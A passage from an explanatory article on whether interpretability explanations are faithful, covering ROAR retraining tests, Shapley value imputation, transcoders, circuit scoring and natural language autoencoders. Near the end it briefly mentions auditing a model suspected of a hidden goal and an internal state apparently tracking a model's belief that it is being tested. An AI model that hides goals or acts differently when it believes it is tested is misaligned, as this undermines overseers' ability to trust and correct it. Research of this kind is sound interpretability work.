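3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images at each level, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
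4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels, or pixels picked by a simple edge detector.

A larger fall counts in the method's favour. The three basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested, including the slope of the output and integrated gradients, did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

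ROAR retrains the network, so the network it tests is no longer the one the attribution describes, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attributions for image classifiers, argues that ROAR is more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose that in the lender's file repayment follows income exactly, but the lender's model predicts it from postcode and is right for 950 of the 1,000 applicants. A new model trained without postcode would use income and be right every time, while one trained without income would use postcode and be right 95% of the time. Removing income causes the larger fall in accuracy, so ROAR favours the attribution that names income, which the lender's model ignores.

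Hooker and colleagues reply that if removing inputs lowers accuracy, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is reasonable if the original model found the most informative inputs, but people often want an explanation because they suspect the model didn't.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The paper fits a least-squares model and removes features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the test seemed to reward a bad ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to go. The demonstration is less clear-cut than it appears, because all 16 features also shared a large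 source of noise. A least-squares model will generally use the uninformative features to cancel that noise in the others, so the original model probably did depend on them. The test without retraining may therefore have correctly shown which features the model used, while ROAR showed which features carried information.

ROAR scores can also improve when an explanation contains no more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, and a similar operation, max-pooling, improved it in 74. Some of these improvements were small.

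The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Networks retrained on these images reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing. Neither pattern depends on the model, but a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels far more easily than it can recover a missing block. Blurring joins high-scoring pixels into patches, so removing them takes away more information about the label.

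### Training the model for the test

Developers can also prepare a model for the test before anyone explains the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this preparation part of their definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They require an attribution to have both agreement, meaning that it predicts the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and validity, meaning that the model's training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. Under this definition, a test that replaces words with random ones is invalid for a model that has never learned to handle such text, however accurate the predictions are.

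Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. During training, the model learns to restore words hidden by a marker, so text with hidden words is a familiar kind of input. An experimenter can later hide one word with the same marker and record how much the model's score for its output falls. Unlike ROAR, this procedure tests the same model that it explains. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. These are the company's own figures. The approach also doesn't help someone who must explain a model that others have already trained.

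Validity also doesn't guarantee that the model's internal variables are labeled accurately. These variables have human-readable labels, such as "sports", but Madsen and colleagues point out that a variable with this label might also encode gender. An attribution could then perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable, even though the label would mislead readers.

Training a model with some inputs missing also changes what removing an input measures, because the model learns to guess what is missing. Suppose the lender trains a new model to reproduce its postcode decisions, sometimes with the postcode hidden. Of the 500 applicants whose income is "yes", 475 live in the approved postcodes, so the best estimate of their approval probability when the postcode is hidden is 0.95. Hiding the postcode of an applicant with "yes" on both inputs therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0.95. Replacing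 it instead with postcodes drawn from the whole file would lower the output to 0.5 on average.

### What stands in for a missing input

The difference between 0.95 and 0.5 is central to a long dispute over Shapley values, which many attribution tools use. A Shapley value starts from a function v(S), the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The score of input i is its average contribution to that output over every order in which the inputs could become known:

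$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d inputs, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. With two inputs there are two orders, so the postcode's score is

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{postcode})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{income})\big]$$

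For an applicant with "yes" on both inputs, the values of v depend on how the analyst fills in unknown inputs. In the interventional, or marginal, approach, the analyst draws the missing input from the whole file, which breaks the link between the inputs. In the conditional, or observational, approach, the analyst keeps the link by drawing only from applicants who share the known input.

| Known inputs | v with the link broken | v with the link kept |
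|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the link broken, postcode scores ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and income scores ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. With the link kept, postcode scores ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.275 and income scores ½(0.95 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.225. Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. If the two inputs always matched, each would score 0.25 with the link kept, whichever one the model used.

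The mathematics of Shapley values doesn't determine which approach to use. Sarpong and Commey explain that only this formula satisfies four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for combined functions combine in the same way. But the conditions apply to v, which the analyst chooses. The model ignores income, but when the link between income and postcode is kept, income still changes v because it helps to predict the postcode. The two approaches are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent.

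People often describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". The argument for breaking the link is that the model doesn't use income, so income should get no credit. A refused applicant who read the score of 0.225 might try to earn more, which would not change the decision. The argument for keeping the link is that breaking it tests the model on unlikely people. For this applicant, half the postcodes drawn from the file would be "no", but only 5% of applicants with a high income live outside the approved postcodes. The lender's simple rule works for any combination, but a flexible model's output on rare combinations may be almost arbitrary. Keeping the link can also help an auditor see which characteristics the decisions track, including ones the model never receives.

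*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications with real data to argue that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) similarly recommends the interventional version for sparse models and the conditional version for models with highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Breaking the link is clearly better here for predicting what happens when someone changes one input and holds the rest fixed, since changing income has no effect on the lender's decision. The conditional scores instead measure what each input reveals.

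*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which is to work out how the other inputs would respond if someone set the known one. In the lender's case, the answer depends on why income and postcode are linked. If the only reason is that higher earnings lead people to move to the approved postcodes, setting income to "yes" makes the postcode "yes" 95% of the time, and the scores are 0.275 for postcode and 0.225 for income. If the only reason is that something else, such as family wealth, influences both, setting income does nothing to postcode, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. The file and the model are identical in both cases, so the analyst needs outside knowledge about the applicants to choose between them.

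Some tools, like the Wells Fargo procedure, compare the applicant with a single reference instead of using averages. The scores then depend heavily on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, equivalent to a lender that requires "yes" on both. For an applicant with "yes" on both, a reference with "no" on both gives each input a score of ½. A reference with postcode "yes" and income "no" gives postcode 0 and income 1. Both sets of scores are correct for the reference used.

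Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work; 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. To compare explanations, they looked mainly at the top features, their order and whether each pushed the output up or down, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. In the lending example, both Shapley versions put postcode first, so someone who compared only the order would miss that one gives income some credit and the other gives it none.

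### From the model to the world

A faithful explanation can tell an applicant why a lender's model refused a loan, because that question is about the model. But scientists often explain a model trained on brain scans or protein data in the hope of learning how the brain or the protein works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't by themselves justify conclusions about the thing being studied. Reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

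Their first case comes from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who in 2021 studied neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Heat-maps highlighted some areas of the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that radiographers add to show left and right. The researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heat-maps had correctly shown that the networks used the markers, which don't cause the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the markers helped to identify. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

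Testing at other hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it wouldn't expose one that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest patient positioning may be one. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a model that uses position and a model that uses signs of disease will make identical predictions at every hospital. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the models. A single sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients could, but the researchers would have to find a ward that positions everyone alike or alter an image. Either step requires some prior knowledge of X-rays and patients.

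In their third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models could still work differently inside, and only one might work as the phenomenon does. A scientist who happened to have that one would be right about the mechanism only by luck, because the evidence would look the same with the other model.

The third case seems to support a narrower conclusion than the first two. If the model's output still matched the real outcome when an experimenter deliberately set the inputs, an accurate account of which inputs change the output would also be accurate about which inputs change the outcome. Only the steps in between would remain unknown. Scientists rarely have such a model, because most models are trained on records in which nobody controlled the inputs.

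Oh and Jin consider the reply that researchers could build causal assumptions into a model so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. They accept that a faithful explanation of such a model might describe the real structure. But the researchers would have supplied that structure when they designed the model, so the explanation would only recover what they had put in. Oh and Jin also accept that accurate tracking can justify trusting a model's predictions without any account of how it works.

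An explanation still has a more modest use, which is to suggest a hypothesis. If a faithful heat-map highlights an unfamiliar region of a scan, doctors have a reason to investigate it. Oh and Jin add that even this use requires outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or a possible experiment. Without that support, doctors cannot tell from the heat-map whether a highlighted region is a sign of disease or a radiographer's marker.

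## Matching outputs while computing them differently

An explanation can correctly predict how a model's output responds to every change in its input and still be wrong about the steps between input and output. Philosophers of science have long discussed the same problem in scientific models. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe the ones that do.

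One of Craver's examples is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, as in a slide rule. They can reproduce a person's skill at multiplying, but most people don't multiply that way. To work out 23 × 47, a person might add 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161 to get 1,081. The sticks add two lengths, log 23 ≈ 1.3617 and log 47 ≈ 1.6721, and the total of 3.0338 is the logarithm of 1,081. If someone changes 23 to 24, both methods raise the answer by 47. Apart from rounding, no test that only changes the two numbers can distinguish the methods.

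They give different answers when something goes wrong inside. A person who forgets to add the 161 gets 920, while a stick that slips by 0.01 gives about 1,106. Craver argues that the search for real mechanisms is useful in practice because someone who knows the mechanism can say when the usual relation between input and output will change or fail, and has more ways to control it. He accepts that an implausible mechanism is good enough for someone who only wants predictions.

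### Transcoders and replacement models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the steps inside a neural network. In a language model, each layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of units that processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of running totals that later layers read. The individual units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have units and so spread each concept over several units.

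A transcoder is a readable stand-in for an MLP. It receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Texas". They can also replace a model's MLPs with transcoders to get a replacement model, and trace its steps from feature to feature.

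Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the move to transcoders was a bigger change from earlier methods than people, himself included, appreciated at the time. A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's activity contains, so an accurate and readable description is valid even if it isn't convenient for studying the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation, so it can give accurate outputs and have readable features while using a different mechanism from the network's.

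Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the layer where they are computed and to every later layer:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

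Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero, and the W terms are learned weights. Training reduces the squared prediction error plus a sparsity penalty, which rises as more features become active.

The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model that used it had the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. This is a hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

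To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds back the transcoder's errors and keeps the attention patterns fixed. Its output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt. This match is built in, so it can't show whether the mechanisms are the same. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and can diverge elsewhere.

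Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of the original model and the replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also switched off individual features and measured the effects on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the replacement model predicted. They conclude that each traced step is a hypothesis that researchers must check by experiment on the original model.

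### A feature for a data point that the model treats like any other

Olah illustrates the problem with a network whose mechanism he knows exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two units for each number:

$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one unit handles positive values and the other negative values. Each training input is a list in which some numbers are random values between −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these units.

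Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the data. The network has no special treatment for p and handles its three ones separately. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and writes p as the output:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

The number λ sets how strongly the feature responds, and b sets its threshold. The feature forms because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active features, and this one feature can reproduce p correctly where three ordinary features would otherwise have to be active. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determines whether the feature appears. The feature would be accurate if the network had memorised p, but only the transcoder had.

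Suppose that λ = 1, b = 2, and the ordinary features stay off near p. At x = p, p·x = 3, so the feature has strength 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature's strength falls to 0.9, and because it writes all three outputs together, the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, wrongly predicting that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

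The table of all such dependencies at a point is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i as input j changes. At p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for the first three numbers and zeros elsewhere in that block, while in this calculation the transcoder's block is all ones. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

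$$\|J_{MLP}-J_{T}\|_F^2=K\cdot\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{MLP}v-J_{T}v\|_2^2$$

The left side sums the squared differences between all the entries, which would take a great deal of computation for a large network. The right side gives the same result on average by multiplying each table by random vectors v and comparing the products, with K as a scaling constant. In the toy case, the penalty removed the special feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers in p remained slightly distorted.

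One known weakness of the remedy is that training can reduce its penalty by creating features with very large weights and very high thresholds. These features change the slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the usual sparsity penalty. Olah used a version of the sparsity penalty that makes this harder.

The other weakness is that a perfect match may be undesirable in a real network. If the network spreads one concept over ten units, the Jacobian will contain one strong pattern for that concept and nine weak ones for other concepts that those units help to represent. Olah considers the weak patterns a side effect that a good explanation should leave out, but a transcoder that matched the whole Jacobian would include them. He describes the note as preliminary, and its experiments cover only a one-layer toy network.

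Olah also argues that there is a limit to how far the mechanisms can differ, because an ordinary per-layer transcoder has to match the network after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a much later layer.

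### Two steps reproduced in one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests what happens when the constraint is weaker. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes four intermediate numbers:

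$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them as i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs a, b, c, d | Intermediate numbers e, f, g, h | Output i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

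The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. A per-layer transcoder, trained for comparison, learned a second layer that read e, f, g and h, as the network's second layer does.

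Changing an intermediate number reveals the error. For the inputs in the first row, setting e to 0 between the layers makes the network compute ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes from true to false. The cross-layer transcoder predicts that the answer stays true, because its answer doesn't depend on e.

The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output weights. If a feature writes equally strongly to N layers, that length is only √N times what it would be for one layer, whereas N separate features would incur about N times the penalty. Training therefore favours doing more of the computation in early features that write to many layers. The researchers suggest penalising each layer's weights separately but had not tested this. Someone who later tried a similar change on Qwen 3, an open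 language model, reported little difference in how active features were spread across the layers.

The study also looked for the same pattern in real language models. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the study traced the support for the model's top answer on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, whereas it built up steadily through the network with per-layer transcoders.

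In one case the two methods gave different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 has seen the MIT licence, a standard software licence, many times, and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features that promote forms of "sell". The verb feature was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing it in the opposite direction made the model write "selling", and similar changes appeared on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent feature, and its explanation looked like pure memorisation.

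The tests on new prompts are good evidence that the verb feature affects Gemma 2's output. The overall comparison is less conclusive because nobody knows Gemma 2's true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the per-layer account could be the mistaken one. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result.

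Collapsing steps is also part of what makes cross-layer transcoders useful, because shorter paths are easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer version had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this also hid an exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and that the original model might use such an exchange.

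### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs are right?

Readers of an early write-up of the Boolean study asked why the missing step was a problem if the transcoder always gave the right output. One said unfaithfulness mattered to him only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1.

It is easy to construct an example of the failure he had in mind. This one-step formula, written by hand, matches the network on all 16 inputs:

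$$\begin{aligned}i'=\;&\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\&+\text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3)\end{aligned}$$

When a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and the rest 0, so i = 1, but the one-step formula gives 0. In this example, the wrong mechanism does give wrong predictions on new inputs.

The researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than giving the right outputs on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. No new input would distinguish them, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. They argued that the purpose of a transcoder is to show how the original model solves the task.

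The objection is reasonable if the only aim is to predict outputs, and it gives researchers something to test. But people also use these explanations to decide which internal part to monitor or change. Someone who relied on the cross-layer transcoder would expect setting e to 0 to leave the final answer unchanged, and would be wrong even on familiar inputs.

### How researchers score circuits

Papers about circuits usually define "faithfulness" more narrowly than this debate does. Researchers keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how closely the result matches the full model's output. This resembles the sufficiency test for rationales, applied to internal parts. Although the test intervenes on the network, its score is still a form of output agreement.

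As with removed inputs, the result can depend heavily on whether the substitute is zero, an average over many prompts, or the signal from a different prompt (resampling). Suppose a unit in the circuit computes ReLU(u + v − 5), where u comes from inside the circuit and v comes from outside and is always close to 5. If v is replaced with zero, the unit stays off unless u exceeds 5, so it may look useless, but if v is replaced with its average, the unit works almost normally.

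Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores pick the better of two circuits of the same size. Their main score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$F_a(S)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here p_M is the full model's distribution over possible outputs for prompt x, and p_{S,a} is the distribution when only circuit S works normally and the researchers replace everything else by method a. Higher scores are better. For most tasks, they judged each circuit by Q, the share of its answers that matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, always with resampling. They call it misranking when F is higher for the circuit with the lower Q.

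They tried this on four tasks in ordinary language models, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and on ten partly artificial models with known mechanisms. They ran four automatic methods for finding circuits and compared the circuits that each method found. These are the results for the ordinary language models, with the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following F when it misranked a pair:

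| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Loss in Q, resampling | Misranked, average signal | Misranked, zero signal | Loss in Q, zero signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% | 11.75 |

Geng and colleagues call the problem an objective-level recovery gap. Even a perfect search would not help if the score it maximises is higher for the worse circuit. They found the same problem without any search, by swapping parts in and out of published circuits. In a task about comparing years, for example, zero replacement misranked 53.4% of pairs of altered circuits, about as many as random guessing would, and the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs had a Q 25.5 points lower on average. Two other scoring formulas didn't solve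 the problem either.

The resampling results are much less dramatic. When F misranked two altered circuits in the ordinary models, the median loss was only 1 point, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three replacement signals per prompt, so one different answer can change Q by a third of a point. Some disagreement is also expected because F compares whole distributions while Q usually counts only matching answers.

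To find the cause, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of the full model's original signals to restore outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. This supports their view that replacing the signals around a circuit distorts how it works. But a pair has only two possible orders, so with up to 50 attempts, some corrections would probably happen by chance. Checking on new prompts reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

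Q also measures how well outputs match, this time under resampling, rather than measuring the mechanism directly, so most of the study shows two output-based scores disagreeing. In a task about completing Python documentation, the published circuit had a Q of only 34%, and circuits from three of the four search methods scored higher on average. The reversals are a good reason not to choose a circuit based on one score, but they can't establish that the model uses the circuit with the higher Q.

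### Several explanations that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests if researchers could check every candidate. They borrowed the word "identifiable" from statistics, where it means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer. Their networks were small enough that they could list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

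They tested the two main ways of looking for a mechanism. One starts with a circuit whose outputs match the full network's, then asks what its parts compute. The other starts with a possible algorithm, then searches for places in the network that could carry out its steps. Both ways produced several incompatible explanations with perfect scores:

| Starting point | What was not unique |
|---|---|
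| A circuit that reproduces the outputs | Many circuits had zero error |
| A circuit that reproduces the outputs | A single circuit had several valid interpretations |
| A candidate algorithm | More than one algorithm matched the network perfectly |
| A candidate algorithm | The same algorithm matched several different sets of units |

The zero-error circuits are unsurprising after the earlier examples, because their test is output agreement. The results for algorithms are more troubling because their test intervenes on the network's internal state. The test comes from causal abstraction, an approach under which an algorithm is a valid simplified description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

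For example, XOR can be computed from two intermediate variables, o ("at least one input is 1") and n ("the inputs are not both 1"), by checking that both are true. Inputs 0 and 0 make o false and n true, while inputs 1 and 1 make o true and n false, so the output is 0 in both cases. Copying only o from the second case into the first makes both variables true, and the algorithm outputs 1.

The researcher then copies the activations of the units supposed to represent o between the same two runs of the network and checks whether the network also outputs 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. Other algorithms also compute XOR, such as one that checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms could both get a perfect score on the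 same trained network.

This test also depends on how researchers are allowed to match the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. A variable might correspond to one unit, to a direction across many units, or to a complicated function of them all. If any function is allowed, an algorithm can pass the test even if the network doesn't use it. In the XOR example, one could label internal states that lead to an output of 1 as "o and n both true", and divide the states that lead to 0 among the other three combinations. Every swap would then give the predicted output, whatever steps the network used. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted matching can align any neural network with any algorithm. They reached perfect accuracy even with language models whose weights were random.

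Researchers therefore restrict the matching, often to linear functions, which match variables to directions in the network's activity. The result of the test then depends partly on whether networks store information that way.

Testing circuits on more inputs doesn't always settle the choice either. In another experiment with small XOR networks, researchers tested circuits with added noise and on inputs far outside the training range. For one network, the circuit that best tolerated noise was not the one that did best on the distant inputs.

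Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Researchers could accept any explanation that makes correct predictions or lets people control the model. If uniqueness matters, researchers need stricter criteria, or an explanation must pass all of several tests. Philosophers often accept multiple explanations of one thing, but usually because the explanations answer different questions or simplify it in different ways. Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the type of simplification the same, so their competing explanations conflict about what happens inside the network. They studied only very small networks, and it's unclear how much ambiguity remains in large ones, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

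### Text that identifies an internal state

Some newer methods describe a network's activity directly in English. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes them as two adapted copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The standard score, the fraction of variance explained, is R² calculated on these numbers instead of on outputs. Scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

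Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the state. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. If so, the score would stay the same if the claim about softening bad news were removed, or replaced by a false claim with a similar effect on the reconstruction.

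They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a replacement model suggested that a "Texas" feature was an intermediate step. The researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have shown the explanation to be wrong, which the reconstruction score could not do because the phrase "the Lone Star State" might identify the same state of the network without describing its role in the answer.

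The argument relies on idealised examples, but Šekrst and Geld also discuss evidence from the original paper. Its researchers deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests the score has some connection with truth. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards wording that is close to the right state, whether or not it is true. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

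The best counter-evidence is that editing a description can change what a model does. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the description to say "mouse", calculated how this changed the reconstructed state, and pushed the model in that direction. Claude then wrote "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the rhyme, but they say the evidence for this comes from the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score.

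Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves treat the descriptions as hypotheses and recommend checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but think it is hardest to follow where it matters most, such as when an auditor suspects that a model has a hidden goal. They propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does, and marking the second part as unverified until someone has edited it, steered the model to match the edit and observed the predicted change.

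Even that can leave the wording of an explanation in doubt. The original researchers found a state that seemed to represent the model's belief that it was being tested. The state responded as expected when they steered the model or made the test prompts more realistic, but a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have responded the same way.

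## Plausibility: whether a reader finds the explanation convincing

Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds an explanation. Someone who reads that a model "believes it is being tested" has to judge that sentence without seeing the network's internal state. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing explanations with human-marked examples, or by collecting ratings from people or from a language model standing in for them.

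### How researchers measure it

For text, annotators mark the words that they think justify the answer, and the researcher compares their marks with the words that the explanation highlights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of HateExplain, a hate-speech benchmark whose annotators highlighted the passages behind their own decisions. A common score is intersection over union:

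$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|}$$

E is the set of words the explanation highlights and H is the set a person marked. If each contains five words and they share three, the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. The equivalent for images is the Pointing Game, which measures the share of heat-maps whose highest point falls inside a hand-drawn box, as in the car example.

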